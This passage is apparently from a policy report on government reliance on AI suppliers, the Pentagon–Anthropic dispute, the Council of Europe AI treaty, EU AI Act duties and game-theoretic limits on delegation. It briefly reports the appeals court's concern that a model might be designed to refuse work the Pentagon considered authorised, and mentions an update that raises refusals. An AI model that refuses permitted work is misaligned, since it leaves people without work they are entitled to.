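Régis and colleagues argue that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the models, computing power and expertise that governments need. Many governments lack the leverage to negotiate audit rights or avoid lock-in, and small countries have the least. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems in Canada's federal register, and all twelve countries in the European parallel audit relied on outside providers for computing infrastructure. Governments are also losing the people who could challenge a supplier. Caputo points out that the US federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI.

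Low introductory prices can make the problem worse. The most that a supplier can charge before it pays the office to leave is roughly

*P = r + S / T*

where *r* is a rival's yearly price, *S* is the one-off cost of switching and *T* is the number of years over which the office spreads that cost. Suppose a rival charges £2 million a year and switching costs £6 million, spread over three years. The current supplier can then charge up to £4 million. If it gave away the first year, it would recover the £2 million it gave up after a single year at the higher price.

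If rehearsing the exit cut the switching cost to £1.5 million, the maximum price would fall to £2.5 million. So the exit plan can save money even if the office never switches suppliers. The office could also use the first contract to fix prices for later years, while several suppliers are still competing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has far more bargaining power than a benefit office. It has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the department and cloud providers test before approving. The department therefore already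 had much of the technical control that the notice and old-version clauses are meant to provide.

The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would permit. Its usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

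On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the military acts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander in combat could hardly wait for such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that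 a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail and should be free not to sell them for uses it considers unsafe. It denied wanting to make military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Courts have split on the designations, which rest on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had violated the procurement law it relied on. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered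 authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority added that the company's motives might well be noble but did not matter.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Nearly every AI supplier could do the same. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

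In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover presumptively every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, though Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

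Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted account of the interview. These restrictions go beyond the two limits in the California court's record, and it is unclear which version of the terms he meant.

Written limits on use are easier to deal with than other supplier influence, because officials can read them and refuse to sign. The appeals court's worry about training is harder to address in a contract. Testing each new model catches many changes in behaviour, but an office cannot test every situation in which a model might refuse to answer or give a slanted answer.

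The dispute also exposed weak exit planning. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, although neither was involved in the argument about weapons. Three days after the president's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", when it should already have known both. The Pentagon itself kept using Claude in the war with Iran, and the Washington Post described the model as "deeply embedded in the military's systems", according to *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* in the American news digest The Week. An exit plan therefore has to cover a sudden government order as well as a supplier's withdrawal.

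### Buying together or running the model yourself

Governments can strengthen their bargaining position by buying together. Régis and colleagues compare this to joint negotiations for vaccines and argue that a group could obtain audit rights, documentation and data portability that its members could not get alone. Members could also share evaluations. If one evaluation costs £300,000, each of 30 offices would pay £10,000. Agreeing on requirements would take time because the members have different laws. If they all chose the same product, one bad update would affect every member, so the group should approve at least two suppliers.

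An office can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers set during training), and run it on government computers. The developer cannot change or withdraw that copy or read the claimants' files, and auditors can rerun an old decision years later. But publishing the weights does not reveal what data the developer used or why the model favours certain answers. The office also has to find security faults and install replacements itself.

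Running a model has high fixed costs. It becomes cheaper than renting one when the number of claims exceeds

*n = F / (p − v)*

where *F* is the yearly cost of computers and staff, *p* is the supplier's price per claim and *v* is the office's own running cost per claim. With invented figures of £1.5 million, £2 and £0.50, the office needs a million claims a year to break even. At 100,000 claims it would pay £15.50 per claim instead of £2. Ten such offices could break even by sharing one installation.

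Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the task. An office should measure it on claims it has already decided. Suppose a closed model makes 20 wrong recommendations per 1,000 claims and an open one makes 35. If caseworkers catch 40 per cent of the errors from either model, they will miss nine more per 1,000 claims with the open model, or 900 a year in an office that handles 100,000 claims annually. That is a lot of extra errors to accept for independence from a supplier. For sorting letters, where mistakes are easy to fix, the weaker model may be good enough.

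Claude Gov suggests a middle way, in which a closed model runs on systems where its developer cannot see or alter it. The government can then use the better model without the risk of silent updates. However, small offices may not be able to get such terms, and the government still depends on the company for the next version.

A government could also build its own systems, but it would have full control only if it also built the underlying model. Britain's Consult, the tool that sorted responses to the water review, was developed inside government but ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. British officials describe such arrangements with companies as "collaborations" instead of procurement. If they conclude that ordinary contract safeguards are unnecessary, they could end up with less protection than in a normal purchase.

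Shared public software can work well. Régis and colleagues give the example of X-Road, an Estonian-led system for exchanging data between public bodies that 20 countries now use. X-Road is a smaller project than a language model, which a government would have to keep retraining to stay close to the best commercial models. Régis and colleagues also warn that building everything in-house slows innovation and creates new single points of failure. In 2025 a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service disabled 647 government systems, and people lost access to essential services for weeks.

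### Who controls a public model?

Public ownership of AI models reduces a government's dependence on companies, but it can increase a ruler's control over the rest of the government. A minister who wants to narrow the rules a model applies to disability awards needs the cooperation of people outside the state if a company supplies the model, but may need only a few technicians who report to her if the state owns it. If the Pentagon had owned a model as good as Claude, it would not have needed Anthropic's consent to use it for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

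Whether that is an improvement depends on how far voters, courts and parliament can still restrain the people in charge. Elected leaders have a much better claim than a company to set military policy when those restraints work. If they no longer do, a company's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks on them, though a fragile one. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

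A country that builds its own model should therefore separate the power to run it from the power to instruct it. A technical agency could operate the model while ministries write their own instructions, and the national audit office could automatically receive a copy of every instruction and every new version. If a minister told the model to cut awards in opposition districts, auditors she cannot dismiss would then have a copy of the instruction.

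## International rules on government use of AI

A minister who controls a public AI model may also have the votes to repeal the law that protects its auditors. She would find it harder to change rules that her country shares with others, though these vary widely in legal force. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and each state carries it out through its own laws. European Union (EU) regulations are supranational law, so they apply directly in all 27 member states, and judges can enforce them against a national government. The United Nations (UN) and the OECD issue principles, which create no legal duties.

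### A treaty with one ratification

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the convention as the only binding international treaty on AI, but as of December 2026 it is not in force.

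The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four states had ratified the next day, it would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027.

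The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. No EU member state has signed separately. Australia took part in the negotiations but has not signed, and the United Arab Emirates neither took part nor signed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists five Latin American countries that helped draft the text, of which only Uruguay has signed.

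The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, suggests why other governments are slower to ratify. Ratifying can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules, and it would start the work of a forum that monitors governments. The article cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because governments gain a good reputation from signing it before they accept its duties. Under general treaty law, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying, but a benefit office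 could probably carry on as before without doing that.

### What the treaty would require

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) extends this to every level of government and to companies under a public contract, so the treaty would also cover the firm that runs the benefit office's system. For other companies, each state decides whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles, Ukraine prefers other measures, and the EU relies on its AI Act.

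Each state would have to give at least one independent body the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, authorities would have to keep records and give people enough information to contest a decision that AI made or "substantially informed", and people would also need somewhere to complain. The "substantially informed" wording is better than the "solely automated" test in EU privacy law because it still protects people when a caseworker signs off on the decision. However, each state may define the phrase for itself, so a government could make it as narrow as the American "principal basis" test.

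States would also need measures to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These would include, where appropriate, testing the system before first use and after any significant modification, which could catch a supplier's update that raises refusals by a fifth. If a state considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it has to assess whether to ban or suspend that use, but no outsider can make that judgment for it.

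Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that early drafts of the convention gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with AI. The negotiators removed these rights in July 2023. The final text requires effective safeguards in accordance with existing law, and the explanatory report gives human review as an example. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States for weakening the text, but the negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders can't establish what each country asked for.

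Stoyanova argues that the abstract wording does not weaken the duties, because states have to read them together with human rights law. Her argument is most persuasive where courts have already ruled, as on secret fraud scoring. She acknowledges that human rights standards for AI are still imprecise. A claimant whose doctor's letter was left out of a machine summary, for example, would have few precedents to cite.

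The organisation's preparatory study favoured a loose framework partly because states would be more willing to accept it. Two years after the signing ceremony, no state has ratified. The drafters gave up specific rights but have not yet got the commitments they hoped for.

States that join must report on their measures to the Conference of the Parties, a body of representatives from member governments, within two years and periodically after that. If the treaty took effect in February 2027, the first reports would be due in February 2029. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty but cannot order a government to do anything. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any state can leave with a little over three months' notice.

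The treaty has no court of its own. People in Council of Europe countries can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights and normally only after they have tried their national courts. Someone in Canada or Japan does not have that option.

### EU duties for public authorities

Some bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. One prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. The Act's longer list of high-risk uses matters more for public authorities.

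| Area | Examples of high-risk uses | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Assessing eligibility, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming essential benefits | Public |
| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence, or the risk that someone will reoffend | Not public |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, or helping officials examine asylum and visa claims | Not public |
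| Justice | Helping judges research the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case | Public |

An authority will have to register its use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and may not use a system that should be registered there but isn't. It will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Articles 14 and 26 also require competent human overseers.

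Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using the system, the benefit office would describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it will affect, what specific harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. It would also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain. The office would then notify a national regulator of the results and add a summary to the database. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment produces no score, and the office does not need the regulator's approval to use the system.

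Some systems on the list can be exempt from these duties if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The Act's introduction gives indexing and searching files as examples of such preparation. This exemption is a serious weakness for detecting whether AI is gradually taking over decisions, because a search tool may already have determined the outcome by rejecting results that the official never sees. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores claimants for eligibility remains high-risk.

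The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Technical standards were late, which is a reasonable argument for some delay. The Official Journal cited the first harmonised standard under the Act only on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Suppliers need not follow the standard, which covers quality management, but regulators will presume that those who do meet the corresponding duty. In August, suppliers would have had no such standard to follow. Delaying the impact assessment is harder to justify, since an office doesn't need a technical standard to work out whom its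 system might harm.

Authorities have even more time for systems they already use. Under the original Act's transition rule, these systems do not have to comply until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly before then. An office can therefore postpone the safeguards by not redesigning an old system, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

The delay fits a wider pattern. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) studied policy documents from the United States, the EU and China up to early 2025. They found that all three had begun to soften their rules in favour of innovation, even though they described the problem differently. The United States worried about falling behind in innovation, the EU about public trust and China about stability.

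### What the UN and the OECD ask of governments

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology, in September 2024. One of its goals is transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight of AI systems". In *Political Machines*, an essay for Global Observatory, the political scientist Eduardo Albrecht objects that the Compact asks technology companies to be more transparent but sets no specific transparency requirement for AI that governments deploy. A government can therefore endorse the goal while keeping its own fraud-detection model secret.

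The Compact also led to an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy. Governments and other participants use the Dialogue to compare approaches, including to transparency and human oversight. Neither can inspect a ministry's AI system, and both exclude military AI. The panel could still make it easier to detect AI gradually taking over government decisions if it reviewed what researchers know about officials' reliance on AI and identified the missing data.

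The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, apply to anyone who deploys or operates AI, including governments. They call for operators to keep a system's data and decisions traceable, and for people harmed by the system to get enough information to understand and challenge its output. These provisions are more useful to claimants than the Compact's general goal, but they are not enforceable in court.

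### One fraud model in different countries

France's family benefits agency has scored households to decide which ones to check. Mark and Morison report that it initially refused to release the code, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys". Suppose a similar model flags a mother whose part-time earnings vary from month to month. An investigator asks for her bank statements, decides that she hid some income and reclaims a year's benefits.

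| Instrument | In a state that accepts it | In a state outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, once in force | The state needs risk controls, records that let her contest the decision and a body that hears complaints | No duty, though a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose |
| AI Act, if the model is high-risk | The agency assesses the impact, registers its use, appoints competent overseers, tells her about the model and explains its role on request | No duty for an agency whose system is used only at home, though a supplier that also sells in the EU must comply there |
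| Global Digital Compact | A political goal of transparency and human oversight | No commitment |
| OECD principles | A political commitment to help her understand and challenge the result | No commitment |

In an EU country, the mother's rights would depend partly on whether the AI Act classes the model as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that authorities use to revoke or reclaim benefits, but the agency could argue that this model only selects households for a check and that the investigator makes the decision. The mother's lawyer would reply that without the score nobody would have asked for her bank statements. If a court agreed with the agency, she would lose the Act's right to an explanation, but privacy law would still protect her data.

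The Framework Convention could help her more in this dispute, since the score may have "substantially informed" the decision even if a person made it. But the EU applies the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, according to a legislative proposal on EU Monitor. The broader wording is therefore unlikely to help a French claimant much unless judges use it to interpret EU law. In Britain, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it, she would have to rely on domestic law and the older human rights convention.

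If the agency already used the model in 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply to it until 2030. If the model flags 10,000 households a year and 5 per cent of the resulting decisions are wrong, about 1,800 households would receive a wrong decision between December 2026 and August 2030, before those duties applied. The duties would give more of these households a way to find out about the score, though they would not prevent every error.

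### Why governments stay in charge of the rules

Governments regard the running of their own offices as a domestic matter, and the Framework Convention largely leaves it to them. States may "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government can decide that its existing laws are enough. Under the convention's explanatory report, administrative measures and non-binding guidance also qualify. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed this flexibility, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

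Some flexibility makes sense because a small country may have one ombudsman who can oversee AI well, while a federation needs separate bodies for its regions. But flexible duties make it hard to show that a government has broken them, and the treaty has no judge to settle disagreements. If the benefit office gives claimants a two-line explanation, a foreign government could call it inadequate and the office's own government could call it suited to the context.

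Security exemptions leave some of the most powerful government AI systems outside these rules. The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Framework Convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exclusions as the usual compromise needed to satisfy many countries. The convention would probably not cover the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if the United States ratified it.

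The rules still cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, so they should apply to the Dutch police system iTrechter. However, a government that wants to avoid scrutiny may call a protest movement or a group of migrants a security threat, and the officials who make that claim often control the evidence for it. A national court or a parliamentary committee with access to secret files is much better placed to test the claim than an international conference of diplomats.

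Enforcement is weak even for systems that the rules clearly cover. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 members had designated both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. That was before the August 2025 deadline, and the number has probably risen since, but the authorities also need staff who can examine a model. The Act gives regulators a strong power to withdraw unlawful systems from the market, but it lets each member state decide how far they may fine public bodies.

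The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 29 countries had established independent oversight bodies for AI. A treaty can require a state to create such a body, but the state's parliament still has to fund it every year. The index recommends public registers, open procurement and accessible ways to challenge decisions as basic requirements for government AI.

### Rules for systems and not for dependence

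The rules focus on identifiable harm from a particular system. If a benefit office uses separate tools to search, summarise and recommend, the AI Act clearly covers the recommendation tool, but it may not cover the others if they count as preparation or office software. An impact assessment has to describe the process in which the high-risk tool is used, so a conscientious office could include the other tools. However, nobody has to measure how much of the work officials still do.

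Neither instrument sets special limits on officials' dependence on a general chatbot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the Framework Convention covers AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. The eight jurisdictions in the paper's sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no duties specific to those models.

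Article 5 is the part of the Framework Convention that comes closest to addressing gradual capture. It requires states to seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine" democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. The explanatory report includes effective oversight of the executive among the things at risk. The article would fit a president who used AI to get around parliament, but it fits less well when thousands of officials each accept a sensible recommendation from an AI system, because none of them is using AI to undermine an institution.

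The treaty could be read more broadly, since its risk duties cover impacts on democracy as well as on individuals. The Conference of the Parties decides the format of national reports, so it could ask every government for override rates and the results of drills without AI. It could do this without amending the treaty, but governments would have to agree, and they may not want to publish the answers.

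### How common standards spread anyway

Rules can influence governments that face no direct penalty for ignoring them, and the best evidence comes from courts. In 2020, a court stopped the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI by relying on the European Convention on Human Rights, a general human rights treaty from 1950 that does not mention computers. The ruling came years before the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply.

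The new treaty could influence such cases before many states ratify it. Stoyanova points out that the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the older convention. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), it relied partly on articles of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted. A claimant in a Council of Europe country that has not ratified the AI treaty could still cite it to argue that a fair procedure includes giving people enough information to contest a score. The Court would not have to agree, and the case would probably take years.

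Money and the prospect of EU membership give governments another reason to comply. Seven of the 20 states that have signed the treaty are candidates to join the EU, so they must align their laws with the AI Act anyway. To prepare for ratification, North Macedonia, one of the seven, planned a legal review after signing.

The EU also makes much of its regional funding conditional on respect for fundamental rights. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023 while the European Commission was withholding money under such a condition, and the Commission then released about €10 billion. The European Parliament sued, arguing that the reform was inadequate. The case shows that withholding funds can lead a government to change its laws, but also that the funder may accept an inadequate reform. It concerned judges, but the same condition could in principle apply to a government's use of a fraud-detection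 model that unlawfully discriminates against claimants.

Purchasing spreads standards between countries through suppliers. A company based anywhere that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to meet the AI Act's requirements. Once it has built the required logging and written the documentation, it may be cheaper to sell the same version to a benefit office in Canada than to maintain two. The office could also write the European requirements into its contract. However, a supplier can switch off features that a customer doesn't request, and buying the system does not subject the office to the Act's duties for public authorities, such as carrying out an impact assessment or giving claimants an explanation.

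Some developers already follow the European rules voluntarily. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a tool that ranks households for humanitarian aid. Its developers chose to meet the AI Act's duties on human oversight and impact assessment regardless of who runs the tool, because the possible harm is the same. They did not wait for December 2027, since adding the safeguards later would mean rebuilding parts of the system. Because of the Dutch childcare scandal, Robodebt and a Jordanian cash-aid programme, they also added a stricter rule that the tool may put households in a queue but never reject one.

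## An agreement between states to limit delegation to AI

Court rulings and suppliers can spread safeguards from one country to another, but they do little to ease the fear, voiced by the UAE's minister for AI, of falling behind a rival that accepts no limits. An agreement between states could ease it if each government could tell whether the others were keeping their promises.

### The argument for coordination

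Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI will often mean giving up something of value, such as speed or lower costs. If only some countries accept that loss, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. So the limits work only if many countries adopt them together. Even then, they expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because governments will be tempted to evade them. They think stopgaps could still allow time to develop more lasting solutions, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for those yet.

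The paper cites work by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever makes them effective, whether or not it is good for their people. This is plausible for weapons but much less obvious for disability benefits, because a state does not lose territory by deciding claims more slowly than its neighbour. If rivals cannot exploit a country's restraint in some area of government, the country can limit AI there without waiting for other countries to do the same.

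### Where rivals punish slow adoption

The pressure to delegate decisions to AI is strongest in defence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). A navy whose missile defences wait for an officer may lose a ship that defences reacting within a second could have saved. But many military decisions take days anyway, so a president gives up very little by spending an hour deciding whether to start a war.

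A country's tax collection matters to its rivals indirectly, because revenue pays for everything else the government does. Suppose a country collects 40 per cent of its national income in tax and spends 2 per cent on defence. If AI helps the tax office collect 1 per cent more revenue, and the government spends all of it on defence, the defence budget grows by a fifth. But most of that gain would come from finding unpaid tax, and an official could still decide whether to demand payment, as long as she had time to look at the case.

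A country with slow permits can lose investment, because a company that wants to build a factory may choose a country that answers in three months over one that takes eighteen. Software can save much of this time by checking whether applications are complete, while officials still judge the effect on a river or a neighbourhood. The losses also build up over years, so a government that sets its limits on delegation too tightly has time to loosen them.

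A state gains little advantage over its rivals by making welfare decisions faster. In a benefit office with 100,000 claims a year, removing the six minutes a caseworker spends on each file saves 10,000 hours, the work of about six people. That is too little to make a state noticeably stronger. The pressure to automate these decisions comes from the office's own budget and from claimants who have waited too long, and a treaty can relieve neither.

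Governments may delegate decisions to AI for prestige, even when they would not do so for power. Writing in the Taipei Times in May 2026, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, criticised the UAE's plan for agentic AI. They predicted that other governments would feel pressure to follow because the UAE presents itself as a global digital model.

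Their commentary names no government that has done so. A new automation target in another country would be weak evidence of the UAE's influence, since governments were adopting AI long before the UAE's announcement. Stronger evidence would be officials citing the UAE's plan or copying distinctive parts of it, such as assessing ministers on how fast they adopt AI. A journalist at an Indian magazine has asked what India could learn from the UAE, but this doesn't show that India's government has decided to copy the plan.

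Concern for reputation can also discourage fast adoption. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to decide how much home care disabled people needed. Some people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care, and courts eventually ordered a halt. A state that delegates badly can therefore hurt itself even if no rival acts, and this changes the kind of agreement it needs.

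### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose every year whether to restrain their use of AI in government decisions or delegate freely. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by delegating. B is in the same position, so both delegate and get 2 points each, when they would have got 3 each if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the treaty.

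The threat of losing future cooperation might solve it. Suppose each state restrains until it catches the other delegating, then delegates forever. Let *d* be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, and *k* the number of years before the other state detects cheating. A cheat gets 4 for *k* years and 2 in every year after that, instead of 3 every year. Restraint is the better choice if

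*3 / (1 − d) ≥ [4 × (1 − dᵏ) + 2 × dᵏ] / (1 − d)*

which simplifies to

*dᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5*

*d* has to be at least 0.50 if detection takes one year, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. A minister who expects to lose the next election may care much less than that about the years after it, so slow inspections could ruin an agreement that both states would otherwise keep.

The same formula shows why limits might work only temporarily. Suppose AI improves until delegating alone is worth 6 instead of 4. The right-hand side rises to (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 0.75, so with four years to detection, *d* must be at least about 0.93. Two governments with a *d* of 0.85 would have kept the agreement before the improvement but would break it now, even though they care no less about the future.

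Permanent retaliation is also risky when inspectors make mistakes. If they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a state each year, the agreement has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years. A temporary penalty allows the agreement to recover from a mistake, but it requires governments to be somewhat more patient than permanent retaliation does. If detection takes one year and the states return to restraint after two years of retaliation, a state gains nothing by cheating as long as *d + d²* is at least 1, which requires *d* to be at least about 0.62.

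Now suppose that delegating alone harms the state that does it, as in Arkansas, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If B restrains, A does best by restraining too, because 3 is more than 2.5. If B delegates, A still does best by delegating. This is an assurance problem. Neither state wants to cheat on an agreement that the other keeps, but each may delegate because it fears that the other will. If *q* is the probability that B restrains, A should restrain when

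*3q + 1 × (1 − q) ≥ 2.5q + 2 × (1 − q)*

or when *q* is at least two-thirds. The states need good reason to trust each other, but they do not need the threat of punishment. Regular visits and published figures might be enough.

The table gives a state 1 when it restrains and its rival delegates, but even that payoff is doubtful for welfare, because a neighbour's automated benefit office doesn't harm a country that keeps its caseworkers. If that country gets 3 whatever its neighbour does, it can restrain on its own. It might still want a treaty to share the cost of audits, or to make it harder for its own next government to abandon the safeguards.

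Governments can also misjudge which situation they are in. A minister who counts only the salaries saved may think that being the only one to delegate is worth 4, when wrongful refusals, appeals and repayments lower the true value to 2.5. Honest audits of early adopters would then reduce the temptation to cheat by showing other governments the harm and expense that delegation had caused.

### What an agreement could contain

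Kulveit and colleagues call for human oversight of critical decisions but do not draft a treaty. The duties in this table are illustrative unless the last column lists a proposal.

| Term | Example of a duty | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to humans | Before the state detains someone or stops their main income, an official who has read the evidence decides | The general idea comes from Kulveit and colleagues, but the wording is an illustration |
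| Staffing and fallback capacity | Each large office can decide a tenth of its cases without AI | None, so the whole duty is an illustration |
| Shared audits | Audit offices run the same tests each year and exchange results | The duty is an illustration, though twelve European audit offices have already compared their governments |
| Incident reports | A state tells the others within 30 days of finding an AI fault that affected more than 1,000 people | The duty is an illustration, though the US and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

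The effect of reserving decisions for humans depends heavily on the wording. If the agreement required only that "a human must be involved", an official could approve 500 refusals with one click. A duty to read the evidence is stricter but takes more staff time. At an hour per file, 100,000 claims would occupy more than 50 full-time staff for a year. The agreement could confine the duty to decisions that do serious harm when they are wrong, such as refusals and cancellations, and let the system approve straightforward claims.

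Keeping enough staff to decide only some claims without AI costs less. At an hour per claim, the same office would need 10,000 hours a year to decide a tenth of its claims this way, or about six full-time caseworkers. They would have to do this work all year to stay good at it. If the AI system failed, they could handle the most urgent claims and train others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to support human participation in key sectors, which could pay for these posts.

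The closest thing to a fallback duty is in American defence policy. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Frudd reported in November that Congress had passed neither.

Countries that sign the agreement could model their incident reporting on medical regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of harm involving medical devices, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists the database among the reasons for the agency's strong accountability. The paper contrasts this with the algorithms that help American judges assess offenders. There is no systematic way to report errors in those algorithms, and American states do not share data on how well they perform. National governments will need a strong reason to share such data with each other, since even states within one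 country have not done so.

### Why a signature is harder to inspect than a missile

Treaty verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, is easiest when there is something to count. Nuclear arms treaties have relied heavily on counting missiles and bombers, because warheads are smaller and easier to hide. A large computing cluster is also fairly visible, because it fills a building, uses a lot of electricity and needs thousands of specialised chips.

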